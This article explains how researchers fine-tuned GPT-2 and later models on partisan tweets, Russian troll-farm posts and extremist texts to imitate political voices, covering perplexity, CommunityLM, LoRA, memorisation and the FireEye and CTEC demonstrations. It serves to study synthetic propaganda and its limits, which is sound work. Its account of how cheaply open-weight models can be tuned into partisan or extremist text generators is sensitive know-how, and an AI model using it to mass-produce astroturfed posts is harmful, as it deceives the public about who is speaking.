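# Language models fine-tuned to imitate partisan social-media posts: GPT-2 and its successors

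## Background: GPT-2, troll farms and the kinds of fake text

Since 2019, researchers have further trained language models that anyone can download on political posts, until the models produced new posts in the same partisan voice. The early experiments used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. One source of training posts was the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company whose staff ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US presidential election. This raised a worry because the IRA had paid a large staff to write its posts, while a model can write posts for the cost of running a computer. The worry involves several claims that are easy to confuse, and the evidence supports some better than others.

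### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text, given the text so far. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. *Attention is All They Need*, an experiment by Rahman, Tully and Foster at the security company FireEye, gives an example in which GPT-2 splits "Immigrants" into "Imm" and "igrants". GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and because these are built from raw bytes, it can represent any string, including hashtags and emojis.

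The arithmetic underneath is short. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it (the vertical bar reads "given"):

p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The same arithmetic also produces text. Suppose someone types "It's disgraceful that", the phrase Rahman and colleagues used to begin their examples. The model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With invented figures, these might be 0.20 for "the", 0.10 for "we" and small fractions for thousands of others. The program then picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the phrase, computes new probabilities and samples again,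 until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text. If "still" had a probability of 0.08 after "we", the chance of drawing "we still" would be 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.008. The chance of any exact wording of a thirty-token post is tiny, so one opening phrase can yield thousands of posts with few repeats.

Random sampling also produces bad text. OpenAI restricted sampling to the most likely tokens at each step (top-k sampling) and still needed a few tries to get a good sample. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, reported that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects that the training text covered heavily, such as Brexit. On technical subjects the model could do poorly. OpenAI picked its published examples by hand, and the quality of posts in any demonstration of machine-written text may likewise be partly due to a person choosing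 the best ones.

The model computes these probabilities from its parameters, the adjustable numbers that are set during pre-training. A training program takes a passage of real text, computes the model's prediction for each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. It repeats this across an enormous collection of text. People don't have to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. The process doesn't include fact-checking, so the model learns to give a high probability to false sentences that many people write.

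Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on WebText, some 40 GB of text from about 8 million web pages. They collected pages linked from Reddit, the discussion site, if the link had earned at least three points of "karma", a rough sign that other users found it worthwhile. The links stop at December 2017. WebText is weighted towards ordinary web pages, and Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-2, as published, wrote fairly formal, well-punctuated prose, unlike a tweet. Making it write like an angry partisan takes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts.

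### GPT-2 beside the models of 2026

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes: 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The original paper miscounts the two smallest as 117 and 345 million, and those figures still turn up. OpenAI published the smallest model immediately but held back the largest for nine months because it feared misuse. Its announcement listed faked social-media content among the dangers.

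Larger versions of GPT-2 produced coherent text more reliably, but even the largest repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. A reader is likely to find one of these errors in a page-long news story but less likely to find one in a two-sentence post, which is probably one reason such a small model was suited to social media.

GPT-2 is an open-weight model, meaning that OpenAI published its parameters and anyone can run and alter it on their own machine. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, and GPT-2 illustrates the difference because OpenAI released only part of WebText, the model's training data. For misuse, the weights are what matter, because anyone with a copy can train the model on whatever they like and no company can refuse their requests.

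Even the largest GPT-2 is tiny by the standards of 2026. Open-weight models now range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot has a model at the top of that range, with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 1,900 times as many as the largest GPT-2. Moonshot called it the largest open-weight system in the world when it appeared in July (Reuters, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, 2026). The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, according to Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, but that is still about 70 times as many as the largest GPT-2 has in total.

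Parameter counts understate how much small models have changed since GPT-2. The smallest of the six models in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) fits on a phone and has roughly a billion parameters, fewer than the largest GPT-2. Its developers, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, pre-trained it on 5.03 trillion tokens. GPT-2's 40 GB of training text is roughly 10 billion tokens, assuming about four bytes per token, so the phone model was trained on about 500 times as much text. The family also includes models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters for consumer hardware, which the developers also offer as a platform for fine-tuning research.

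Newer models should do at least as well wherever GPT-2 succeeded in the older experiments, but the failures reported in those experiments may be out of date.

### The operation the experiments copied

The IRA began work in St Petersburg in mid-2013. *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, by DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, analysed data that Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had handed over. The US Senate's intelligence committee requested the analysis, which was done in 2018. It describes the IRA as resembling a marketing agency, with a central office and more than a thousand trained employees working in shifts around the clock. The IRA first targeted Ukrainians and Russians, and later Americans. Its budget exceeded $25 million, including $12.2 million for 2017.

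DiResta and colleagues found that staff ran the Twitter personas by hand, though much of the press coverage at the time was about bots. The personas formed clusters that roughly matched three audiences (Black Americans, the left and the right), and staff used them to talk with real users, set up polls and join hashtag games. On Facebook and Instagram, most posts on a given page or account built solidarity within the group, with political messages scattered among them. The operation favoured Donald Trump. Right-wing personas backed him from the early primaries on, while the left-wing ones on Twitter mostly attacked Hillary Clinton and promoted Bernie Sanders or the Green candidate Jill Stein.

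For *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum*, Freelon and Lokot (2020) collected about 2.06 million replies to tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) and grouped the users who wrote them by which IRA accounts they replied to. Four right-wing communities contained 47.5% of these users, a left-wing community 16.5%, and a community concerned with Black American issues 14%. The users mostly shared the politics of the personas they replied to.

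Attention was also very uneven. In three of the four right-wing communities, a single IRA account drew more than 80% of the replies. DiResta and colleagues counted about 10.4 million tweets from 3,841 accounts across the whole operation, but a few personas with a following attracted much of the response, and a program that writes more posts does not by itself give an account followers.

The posts outlived the accounts, because news organisations and the platforms published them. Rahman and colleagues drew on four archives:

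- NBC News published over 200,000 tweets from 2014 to 2017.
- FiveThirtyEight, a news site, published more than 1.8 million tweets from 2012 to 2018, with each account sorted by type. The types include Left Troll, Right Troll and Fearmonger, the last for accounts that mainly spread invented news.
- Twitter's own election archive supplied almost 3 million tweets.
- Reddit identified 944 accounts of suspected IRA origin, along with their posts and comments.

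The troll tweets are convenient for training both text generators and detectors, and Rahman and colleagues used them for both. They are short political posts, available in bulk, and some are already labelled by the side the account pretended to be on. But a Right Troll tweet is a St Petersburg employee's idea of how an American conservative talks, so a model trained on such tweets learns to imitate that idea rather than the way American conservatives actually write.

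### Sorting the kinds of fake text

People who write about this subject use half a dozen terms loosely, partly because the terms are about different things. Some are about whether a statement is false, and others are about what its author intended, whether a machine wrote it, or how many people seem to support it.

| Term | Meaning | Must it be false or misleading? | Must a machine write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
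| Misinformation | False or misleading content, whatever the motive of the person spreading it | Yes | No |
| Disinformation | False or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive | Yes | No |
| Propaganda | Communication meant to advance a political cause | No | No |
| Neural fake news | False or misleading news text from a neural language model | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic propaganda | Machine-written text meant to advance a political cause | No | Yes |
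| Astroturfing | Faking the appearance of widespread public support or opposition | No; the pretence concerns who is speaking | No |

The researchers who built Grover, a 2019 model that could both write and detect "neural fake news", popularised that term. An influence operation is an organised and usually concealed effort to shift a public's opinions or behaviour, and it can use everything in the table at once.

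Even specialists use the word "disinformation" differently. Freelon and Lokot apply it to the IRA's campaign, although they found that its posts mixed facts and inflammatory opinions with outright falsehoods. The word fits the campaign because the IRA used false identities throughout. Many of the posts would not qualify under the narrower definition, which applies to individual statements.

Suppose a thousand fake accounts post on the same afternoon that a senator missed a vote, and the senator did miss it. This is astroturfing, and also propaganda if the aim is to hurt the senator. If a model wrote the thousand versions, it is synthetic propaganda. It isn't misinformation, or disinformation on the narrow definition, because the claim is true. A fact-checker who looks into the claim will mark it true and may even help spread it. The deception is in the fake identities, which the fact-checker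 doesn't examine. Actual IRA personas also posted things that weren't false claims. One congratulated a Texas schoolchild on winning a spelling bee, and others offered opinions, which a fact-checker can't mark true or false. When Freelon and Lokot wrote, both Facebook and Twitter had rules against "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which apply to accounts regardless of what they post.

A false story that a person wrote sincerely is nearly the reverse. For example, someone might misread a local election notice and tell the neighbours that the polling station has closed. This is misinformation and fits no other category in the table. The right remedy is a correction, and a search for machine-written text or fake accounts would find nothing. If an influence operation then copies the story, knowing it to be wrong, the same words become disinformation, and no program that reads only the text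 could tell the two apart.

A declared parody bot is an account whose profile states that a program writes its posts in the style of some politician. Its statements may be absurdly false, and a detector of machine-written text would be right to flag every one, but the account doesn't mislead anyone about who is speaking. If its jokes all serve one party, it is openly producing synthetic propaganda. This openness depends on readers seeing the declaration, which is lost when someone shares a screenshot without the profile. Parody can also be a cover for a troll farm. Some of the IRA's Russian-language accounts parodied or impersonated real officials, including the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov.

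None of these labels settles whether a post had any effect. The IRA's record is a good illustration, because people wrote its posts and nobody had to wonder whether they could pass for human writing. Facebook estimated that the operation reached 126 million people on its platform. DiResta and colleagues still could not gauge what it did to those people, partly because the platforms had left out users' comments and any data on how they came to follow the accounts. A model that writes in a partisan voice raises five questions, each of which needs its own evidence:

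1. Does it imitate, so that its posts resemble those of the partisans in its training text?
2. Do its posts pass as human with the people who read them?
3. Do they persuade, in the sense that readers' opinions or behaviour change?
4. Do the posts, and the accounts that carry them, escape detection?
5. Do they reach people in the first place?

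## How fine-tuning makes a small model write like a partisan

Fine-tuning repeats the pre-training procedure on partisan posts, starting from the developer's published parameters. Any slant the model picks up comes from learning to predict those posts one token at a time, not from a hand-written rule such as "praise this senator".

### The training objective and perplexity

Training lowers a single number called the loss. To get it, the training program takes the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, takes the negative logarithm of each, and averages them. For a post of n tokens:

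loss = −(1/n) × [ln p(s₁) + ln p(s₂ | s₁) + … + ln p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)]

A token to which the model assigned a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss therefore comes mostly from tokens to which the model assigned low probabilities, which are where a partisan's wording differs from ordinary web prose.

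Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens at every step. Take an invented post of five tokens, "The media lied to us", with invented probabilities before and after fine-tuning on angry political tweets:

| Token | Probability before | −ln | Probability after | −ln |
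|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| media | 0.002 | 6.215 | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| lied | 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| to | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| us | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| Average (the loss) | | 3.224 | | 2.303 |
| Perplexity | | 25.1 | | 10.0 |

The probability of the whole post rises a hundredfold, from one in ten million to one in 100,000. All of the increase comes from "media", "lied" and "us". The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so when "lied" becomes more likely after "The media", other words, such as "reported" or "said", become less likely.

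Perplexity can also fall because the model has memorised its training posts, so researchers usually compute it on similar posts that were not used in training.

### Why little data is enough

In the example, "to" has the same probability after "lied" in both columns, because GPT-2 learned that pattern from WebText. It also learned who the better-known politicians are, so a set of tweets doesn't have to supply either. Fine-tuning on the tweets changes the length of the text, the tone, the use of hashtags and which words tend to follow which names.

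Lin, Ravichander and colleagues measured how much this kind of training changes a model's output in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They had a chat assistant write answers, then checked how its base model would have ranked each token the assistant chose. With Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, the assistant's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that shifted were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while the facts in the answers mostly came from the base model. The study tested polite assistants, and the figures for partisan tweets may differ. But the finding fits what *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as the dominant view, that fine-tuning mainly draws out what a model learned in pre-training and that about a thousand examples can be enough.

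Fine-tuning can shift a model's opinions as well as its style, and with even less data. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a far more capable OpenAI model than GPT-2, on 200 questions and answers about economics. The answers were in dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Two hundred answers about economics can't teach a model what conservatives think about prisons, so it must already have learned which opinions tend to go together, and the fine-tuning determined which set it expressed.

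Training GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics seems to have made it more extreme in general as well as more conservative. Graham and colleagues also used prompts that probed for hard-left views and had another model score the answers for extremity from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.11, and the fine-tuned version scored 0.31.

It is less clear whether a model as small as GPT-2 generalises this way. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) also found that slanted training on some topics carried over to others, and its results suggested that larger models are more vulnerable. A small model may need more examples on each subject.

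### CommunityLM: one model for each party

The clearest example with GPT-2 itself is *CommunityLM* (2022), by Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They fine-tuned two copies of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), one on tweets by Republican users and the other on those by Democratic users.

The team had to infer each user's party. They took about a million active American accounts and classed people as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They set a higher threshold for Democrats because Twitter had far more Democratic users than Republican ones. The higher threshold may mean that the Democrats in the data are more committed partisans than the Republicans. The team ended up with 182,788 Democrats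 and 72,186 Republicans.

The Republicans wrote 4,759,441 usable tweets between January 2019 and 10 April 2020, and the team drew the same number at random from the Democrats' larger total. Each set contains roughly 100 million words, or about 1% of GPT-2's pre-training text.

Jiang and colleagues then gave both models the words "Dr. Fauci is a" and looked at the most probable next words. Anthony Fauci was a leading public voice on the US response to COVID-19 at the time.

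| Rank | Republican model | Democratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | liar (2.96%) | hero (10.36%) |
| 2 | joke (2.67%) | true (3.63%) |
| 3 | hero (2.13%) | national (2.08%) |
| 4 | doctor (1.62%) | physician (2.06%) |
| 5 | great (1.61%) | great (1.93%) |

Both models started from the same parameters, so the difference in their predictions comes from the tweets. "Hero" is almost five times as likely in the Democratic model, but it is still the third most likely word in the Republican one. The five words listed make up only 11% of the Republican model's probability and 20% of the Democratic model's. A few hundred posts sampled from either model would include praise, abuse and neutral remarks, in proportions that differ between the models.

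Fauci's surname occurs only 931 times in the Democratic set and 1,219 times in the Republican one, or about once every 4,000 to 5,000 tweets. So the models presumably also drew on how each side talks about other officials and experts.

### The test against a survey

One set of word probabilities proves little, so Jiang and colleagues compared their models with the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters. In April 2020, 3,080 adults had rated 16 public figures and 14 groups for ANES on a scale from 0 to 100. The groups included feminists, labor unions and big business. The comparison had four steps:

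1. For each person or group, the researchers noted which party's supporters gave the higher average rating. Democrats did so for 21 of the 30 and Republicans for nine.
2. They had each model write 1,000 continuations of a short opening, such as "Joe Biden is the".
3. A separate program classified each continuation as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), and the researchers averaged the results.
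4. They predicted that the party whose model had the higher average would be the warmer one in the survey.

Always answering "Democrats" would be right 70% of the time. The table gives each method's accuracy with the opening that worked best for it.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One GPT-2 fine-tuned on both parties' tweets | 53.33% |
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70% |
| GPT-2 as published, with "As a Democrat, I think" or the Republican equivalent in front | 77.33% |
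| Two GPT-2 models trained on the tweets alone, without pre-training | 90.67% |
| Surname search in the real tweets, with no language model | 93.33% |
| GPT-3 Curie, a larger OpenAI model, with the same kind of prompt | 93.33% |
| Two fine-tuned GPT-2 models | 97.33% |

The top figure, an average over five runs, corresponds to 29 or 30 correct answers out of 30. The models missed only "White people", whom the two parties had rated just six points apart.

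The most important comparison is with the surname search, which averages the sentiment of the real tweets that contain a name. It got 28 of the 30 right, so the fine-tuned models gained only about one item over a method that generates no text. That margin depends on the wording of the opening, since accuracy was between 84.67% and 96% with the other three openings. It also depends on the sentiment program, since the best fine-tuned result fell to 93.33% with a simpler one, the same as the search. Fine-tuning clearly beat the unaltered GPT-2. It also beat training on the tweets alone, probably because pre-training had supplied some general knowledge about the people named.

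The test only concerns which side is warmer, so a pair of models can pass it while being wrong about how warm either side is. For example, Republicans in the survey gave Fauci an average of 58 out of 100 and Democrats 67, so both parties were mildly favourable, yet the most likely word in the Republican model was "liar". People who tweet about a public figure probably feel more strongly about him than people who answer a survey, and a model trained on political tweets imitates the partisans who post rather than the party's voters in general.

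### Why one model for both sides failed

Jiang and colleagues also trained single models on both sets of tweets together and used the phrases "As a Democrat, I think" and "As a Republican, I think" to prompt for each side's view. Across all the openings, accuracy ranged from 38% to 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing and 70% for always answering "Democrats". The researchers suspect that the two sides' feelings about each name cancelled out.

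The form of the data makes this plausible. The tweets were not labeled by party. When half the tweets praise a senator and half attack her, the model minimizes its loss by giving both kinds of words a moderate probability. People also rarely begin a tweet with "As a Democrat, I think", so the training data had few examples connecting that phrase with one set of opinions.

Labelling each tweet with its political side appears to solve much of the problem. In *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies* (2023), He, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on the same collection of tweets, but before each tweet they put an instruction that named its side. They could then get either side's view from the same model by changing one word of the instruction. They compared its output with real tweets about COVID-19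 and abortion and with tweets by members of Congress. It matched the emotions and moral themes of each side well but was less accurate about stance, meaning whether a post is for or against something. By one measure, the unaltered Llama 2 was generally closer than the fine-tuned model to the real spread of stances. Llama 2 is also more than 50 times the size of the GPT-2 that Jiang's team used, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

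### Copying, style, stance and argument

Many of the posts the CommunityLM models wrote were already in their training data. Jiang and colleagues checked the posts produced with the best-scoring kind of opening and found in that data 64.93% of the Republican model's posts and 69.56% of the Democratic model's. About two-thirds of the output behind the 97% figure was real tweets, so the method is more like the surname search than it first appears.

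It is unclear how much of the copying comes from the way the team generated the posts, because they describe their method inconsistently. In one passage they report greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token, and in another they report random sampling. Their averages over 1,000 posts only make sense with sampling, because greedy decoding would produce the same post every time. But they also advise anyone who wants fewer copies to move away from greedy decoding, which suggests that the copying rates came from it. If they sampled at random and two-thirds of the posts were still copies, the models had memorised their training tweets very thoroughly.

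Their other suggestion was to make fewer passes through the training tweets than the ten they used. Later work supports this. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with between 1.4 and 70 billion parameters. After each pass, they gave the model the first part of a training text and checked whether it reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly. Copying rose steeply in the first few passes, often before perplexity on unseen text reached its lowest point. A developer who stops training at the lowest perplexity may therefore already have a model that reproduces parts of its training text word for word.

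Repetition in the training data increases copying. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on scientific papers and varied how often each text occurred. When every text appeared 20 times, a plagiarism detector flagged more than half of the smallest model's output as close paraphrase of the training text. Larger versions of GPT-2 copied more. Political tweets are full of slogans that thousands of people repeat, so a model trained on them is likely to copy the slogans first.

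When people say that a model writes like a partisan, they may mean that it copies partisan posts, imitates their style, takes a consistent stance, or makes arguments. Suppose that one training tweet reads "Labor unions are the backbone of this country." A model that produces this sentence has copied it. A model that writes "This parking ticket is a DISGRACE!!!" has imitated the style of an angry tweet without any political content. If a model's output favours unions across hundreds of different openings, in wording that appears in no training tweet, it has a consistent stance. An argument also gives a reason, for example that one worker has little bargaining power alone and more as part of a union.

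CommunityLM gives good evidence about the average stance of its models' outputs, including tweets they copied. It doesn't show whether the models can argue for a stance, because the researchers capped each output at 50 tokens and kept only the first line. That hardly matters for imitating tweets, since real partisan tweets often give no reasons either.

Stance also depends on more than loaded words. Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023), in *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2*, identified the words that the largest GPT-2 was more likely to produce when a prompt described the text as politically biased, and pushed the probability of those words towards zero. They suppressed "Trump" most often. The method reduced an automatic measure of political bias by only 21%, compared with 47% for profanity. The scoring was rough, but it suggests that most of the slant remains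 after the obvious words are removed.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

In *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis*, Halterman (2023) describes three ways to control what a language model writes. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. Prompting changes the text that the model continues and leaves the parameters as they are. Adjusting how the program samples from the model's probabilities makes the output more varied or more repetitive, but doesn't teach the model anything new about how partisans talk.

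Halterman notes that prompting works poorly when the model has seen little of the kind of text wanted or when a short prompt can't easily produce it. A headline makes a good prompt for a news story because it sums the story up, but tweets have no equivalent. Fine-tuning avoids the problem, but it needs a collection of example texts, more computing power and usually some programming.

Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting for GPT-2, which reached 97.33% in the ANES test with fine-tuning and 77.33% with prompting alone. GPT-3 Curie reached 93.33% with a prompt, an early sign that more capable models would need fine-tuning less. Lin and colleagues later turned base models into passable assistants by putting three worked examples and some instructions in the prompt. With some strong base models, this matched or beat the versions that developers had fine-tuned.

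Fine-tuning still seems to push a model's politics further than prompting does. Graham and colleagues put five of their economics answers into the prompt of the original GPT-4.1 and compared it with the fine-tuned version. The prompt moved the model's views in the same direction as fine-tuning, but only a fraction as far.

The evidence on style is less favourable to fine-tuning. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open-weight models reply to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They judged the imitation by how well a trained classifier could separate the model's replies from human ones. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies to the prompt improved the imitation for nearly every model, while adding a written description of the user's personality made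 almost no difference. Fine-tuning helped some models, mainly those already tuned to follow instructions, and made others worse.

Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning last, to prompts that already contained the user's description, old replies and relevant earlier posts, which made it harder for fine-tuning to show a benefit. Their result shows that fine-tuning adds little to a very good prompt, but it doesn't show how fine-tuning compares with an ordinary prompt.

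In the same experiment, the settings that made replies sound most human also made them further in meaning from what the real users had written. On Reddit, for example, the typical similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on a scale where 1 means practically the same content.

### Low-rank adaptation

CommunityLM adjusted every parameter of GPT-2, which is practical for a model with 124 million of them. With billions of parameters, memory and storage become a problem, because the training program keeps extra numbers in memory for each parameter it adjusts, and each new voice needs a full copy of the model. The usual solution now is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2021.

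Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes these and trains a small correction to some of them. If W₀ is one of the original matrices, the adapted version is:

W = W₀ + B × A

B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and their product has the same shape as W₀. Suppose that W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and therefore a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and four columns, and A has four rows and 1,000 columns, the two have 8,000 numbers between them. The four is the rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be. B starts out full of zeros, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. Training then adjusts only A and B, with the same objective as before. (In practice a constant also scales the correction.)

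LoRA works because the change that fine-tuning makes is usually much simpler than the model itself, so a small set of corrections can capture it. Hu and colleagues tested it on the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, using a standard test of turning structured data into sentences. LoRA scored 70.4 for overlap with human-written answers, compared with 68.2 for full fine-tuning, and trained only 0.35 million numbers, a thousandth as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the corrections took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. A hundred versions would fit in about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, instead of 35 terabytes. This lets one base model imitate many partisan voices, each stored in its own small file.

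Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind when the data exceed what its small matrices can hold. Earlier comparisons collected in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) show LoRA trailing full fine-tuning by an average of about two points across more than 100 language tasks, and by more in programming and mathematics. LoRA should have ample capacity for a few thousand posts in one voice, but it might not for nearly five million tweets, as in CommunityLM, at least at a low rank.

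Learning the training text less closely can be an advantage, because the model then copies less of it. In Wang and Li's experiments, LoRA kept copying close to zero in all four sizes of GPT-2 when every text appeared ten times, and in the smallest size even when every text appeared 20 times. Consistent with this, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA changes the next-token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does and keeps the model closer to what it learned in pre-training. The high copying rates in CommunityLM may therefore result from full fine-tuning with many passes, and a LoRA version of the same experiment might produce more original posts.

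People without technical training can now fine-tune a model very easily through OpenAI's online interface, according to *When Detection Fails* (2025).

### The same models as a way to study opinion

Most of this research is unrelated to propaganda. Jiang and colleagues built their models to let people explore how the other party sees the world, and they present the method as a starting point for talking to a community. They warn against drawing conclusions from a single generated tweet and rely on averages over many. In related work, He and colleagues aimed to anticipate how each side would react to a controversy.

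Others use fine-tuned models as stand-ins for people in simulated social networks. Models straight from the developer are too pleasant to behave like social-media users. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) describes training four models on Bluesky posts with LoRA to correct this. The training mostly improved their match with data on human opinions, but it did not help the one model that its developers had already designed to mimic human thinking.

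Political scientists also use synthetic posts to train other software. Halterman fine-tuned a model to write tweets about the fighting in Ukraine and used prompts to generate populist manifestos in 22 languages. Researchers can then train a program to recognise such texts without paying people to label thousands of real ones, although each synthetic example usually helps less than a real one. He also recommends attaching a notice to every synthetic text so that nobody mistakes it for a real one.

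Memorisation undermines one attraction of synthetic tweets, which is that researchers could share them freely when privacy or copyright prevents them from sharing the originals. If two-thirds of the output is copied verbatim from the training data, as in CommunityLM, a researcher who publishes it as synthetic data is mostly publishing what real people wrote.

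## What the demonstrations showed

Jiang and colleagues could check CommunityLM against a survey of voters, but most people who fine-tuned GPT-2 on political text had no such benchmark, and several published little more than a few samples. Their models imitated a troll farm, four extremist ideologies, a president, a news site and members of the public writing to a government agency. By 2025, a researcher could produce eight political personas from one model without fine-tuning.

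Nearly all of this work is about imitation. Only one of the 2019 demonstrations tested whether readers could tell the output from human writing, and none measured whether it changed their minds.

### A troll farm

Rahman and colleagues published their FireEye experiment in November 2019. They pooled the four IRA archives, sampled the English-language posts and fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 on them. When they typed "It's disgraceful that", the model generated short, outraged posts ending in hashtags and emojis. They printed a few of these posts without explaining how they had chosen them.

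The pooled data included posts from both Left Troll and Right Troll accounts, so the FireEye model may have blurred the two sides, as Jiang and colleagues' combined model did, though nobody measured the FireEye model's stance. Outrage and hashtags are common to trolls on both sides, so pooling the posts would preserve them. The model probably imitated the troll farm's house style more than the political voice of either side.

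Only one measurement, a comparison of perplexities, bears on imitation. The team trained a separate model on each of the three Twitter archives (the Reddit archive was too small) and set aside a third of each archive as test posts. It then computed the perplexity of the three models and the unaltered GPT-2 on each set of test posts. Each fine-tuned model did best on test posts from its own archive. The model trained on Twitter's own election archive had the lowest average perplexity across all three sets.

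Each model had learned something specific to its archive, but it is harder to say what, because all three archives consist of tweets from the same organisation. They cover different years, and the FiveThirtyEight posts came from only three types of account. Repetition could also have helped. If a troll posted the same sentence fifty times, some copies would probably end up in the training posts and others in the test posts, and the model would predict the test copies easily because it had trained on the same sentence.

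Rahman and colleagues used the grid to decide which archive to train a detector on, and it suits that purpose. But they also concluded that they had generated "credible synthetic text with low perplexity scores". They calculated perplexity on real IRA posts, which measures how well the models predicted what the trolls had written but not whether the models' own posts were credible.

*Repurposing Neural Networks to Generate Synthetic Media for Information Operations* (Tully and Foster, 2020) presented the GPT-2 work again, alongside fake portraits and a clone of the actor Tom Hanks's voice. Its main addition was information about cost. The 2019 experiments had used up to eight graphics processors, but Tully and Foster now fine-tuned GPT-2 on one in a few hours, and they put the price of fine-tuning such a model at tens of dollars. The slides for their talk, *Repurposing Neural Networks* (2020),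 list the cost of pre-training GPT-2 as $43,000.

Tully and Foster also argued that because people skim social media and are used to errors, a fake post only needs to be "good enough" that some vocal users don't question it. That is plausible, but FireEye did all of this work offline and describes no test on readers, so it doesn't show whether people would believe the posts or be persuaded by them, or how far the posts would spread. The machine-made material FireEye had found in influence operations by then was profile photos. One pro-Cuban network hadn't fully cropped out the caption that named the image generator. For text, Tully and Foster describe operations that posted the same words repeatedly, which they expected language models to make unnecessary.

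### An ideology

While OpenAI was holding back the larger versions of GPT-2, it asked outside partners to study how people might misuse the model. One was the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. *To See the Future of Disinformation, You Build Robo-Trolls* (Simonite, 2019) quotes its director, Jason Blazakis, as saying "we want to see what dangers may lie ahead". CTEC collected four sets of extremist texts (white supremacist, Islamist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist) and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each.

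The researchers then checked the output for ideological consistency by comparing the four models with one another and each model with its own source texts, according to Solaiman and colleagues. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 picks up the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly and can write "substantively consistent text".

CTEC measured this consistency with keywords and topic clusters. A keyword comparison checks whether the terms that stand out in the source texts also stand out in the output. Topic clustering groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, so the output of a good anarchist model should be grouped with anarchist texts. Both methods are cheap to run and need no human judges, but they are proxies because they mostly ignore how the words fit together. "The workers will defeat capital" and "Capital will defeat the workers" have identical keywords and would fall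 into the same cluster. A jumble of slogans or a passage copied from the training text would also score well.

The choice of the four ideologies also makes the test easier. Islamists and anarchists use such different vocabularies that a model could produce distinct text for each without imitating either accurately. A harder test would be whether people who know a movement's factions would mistake the output for the writing of a particular faction.

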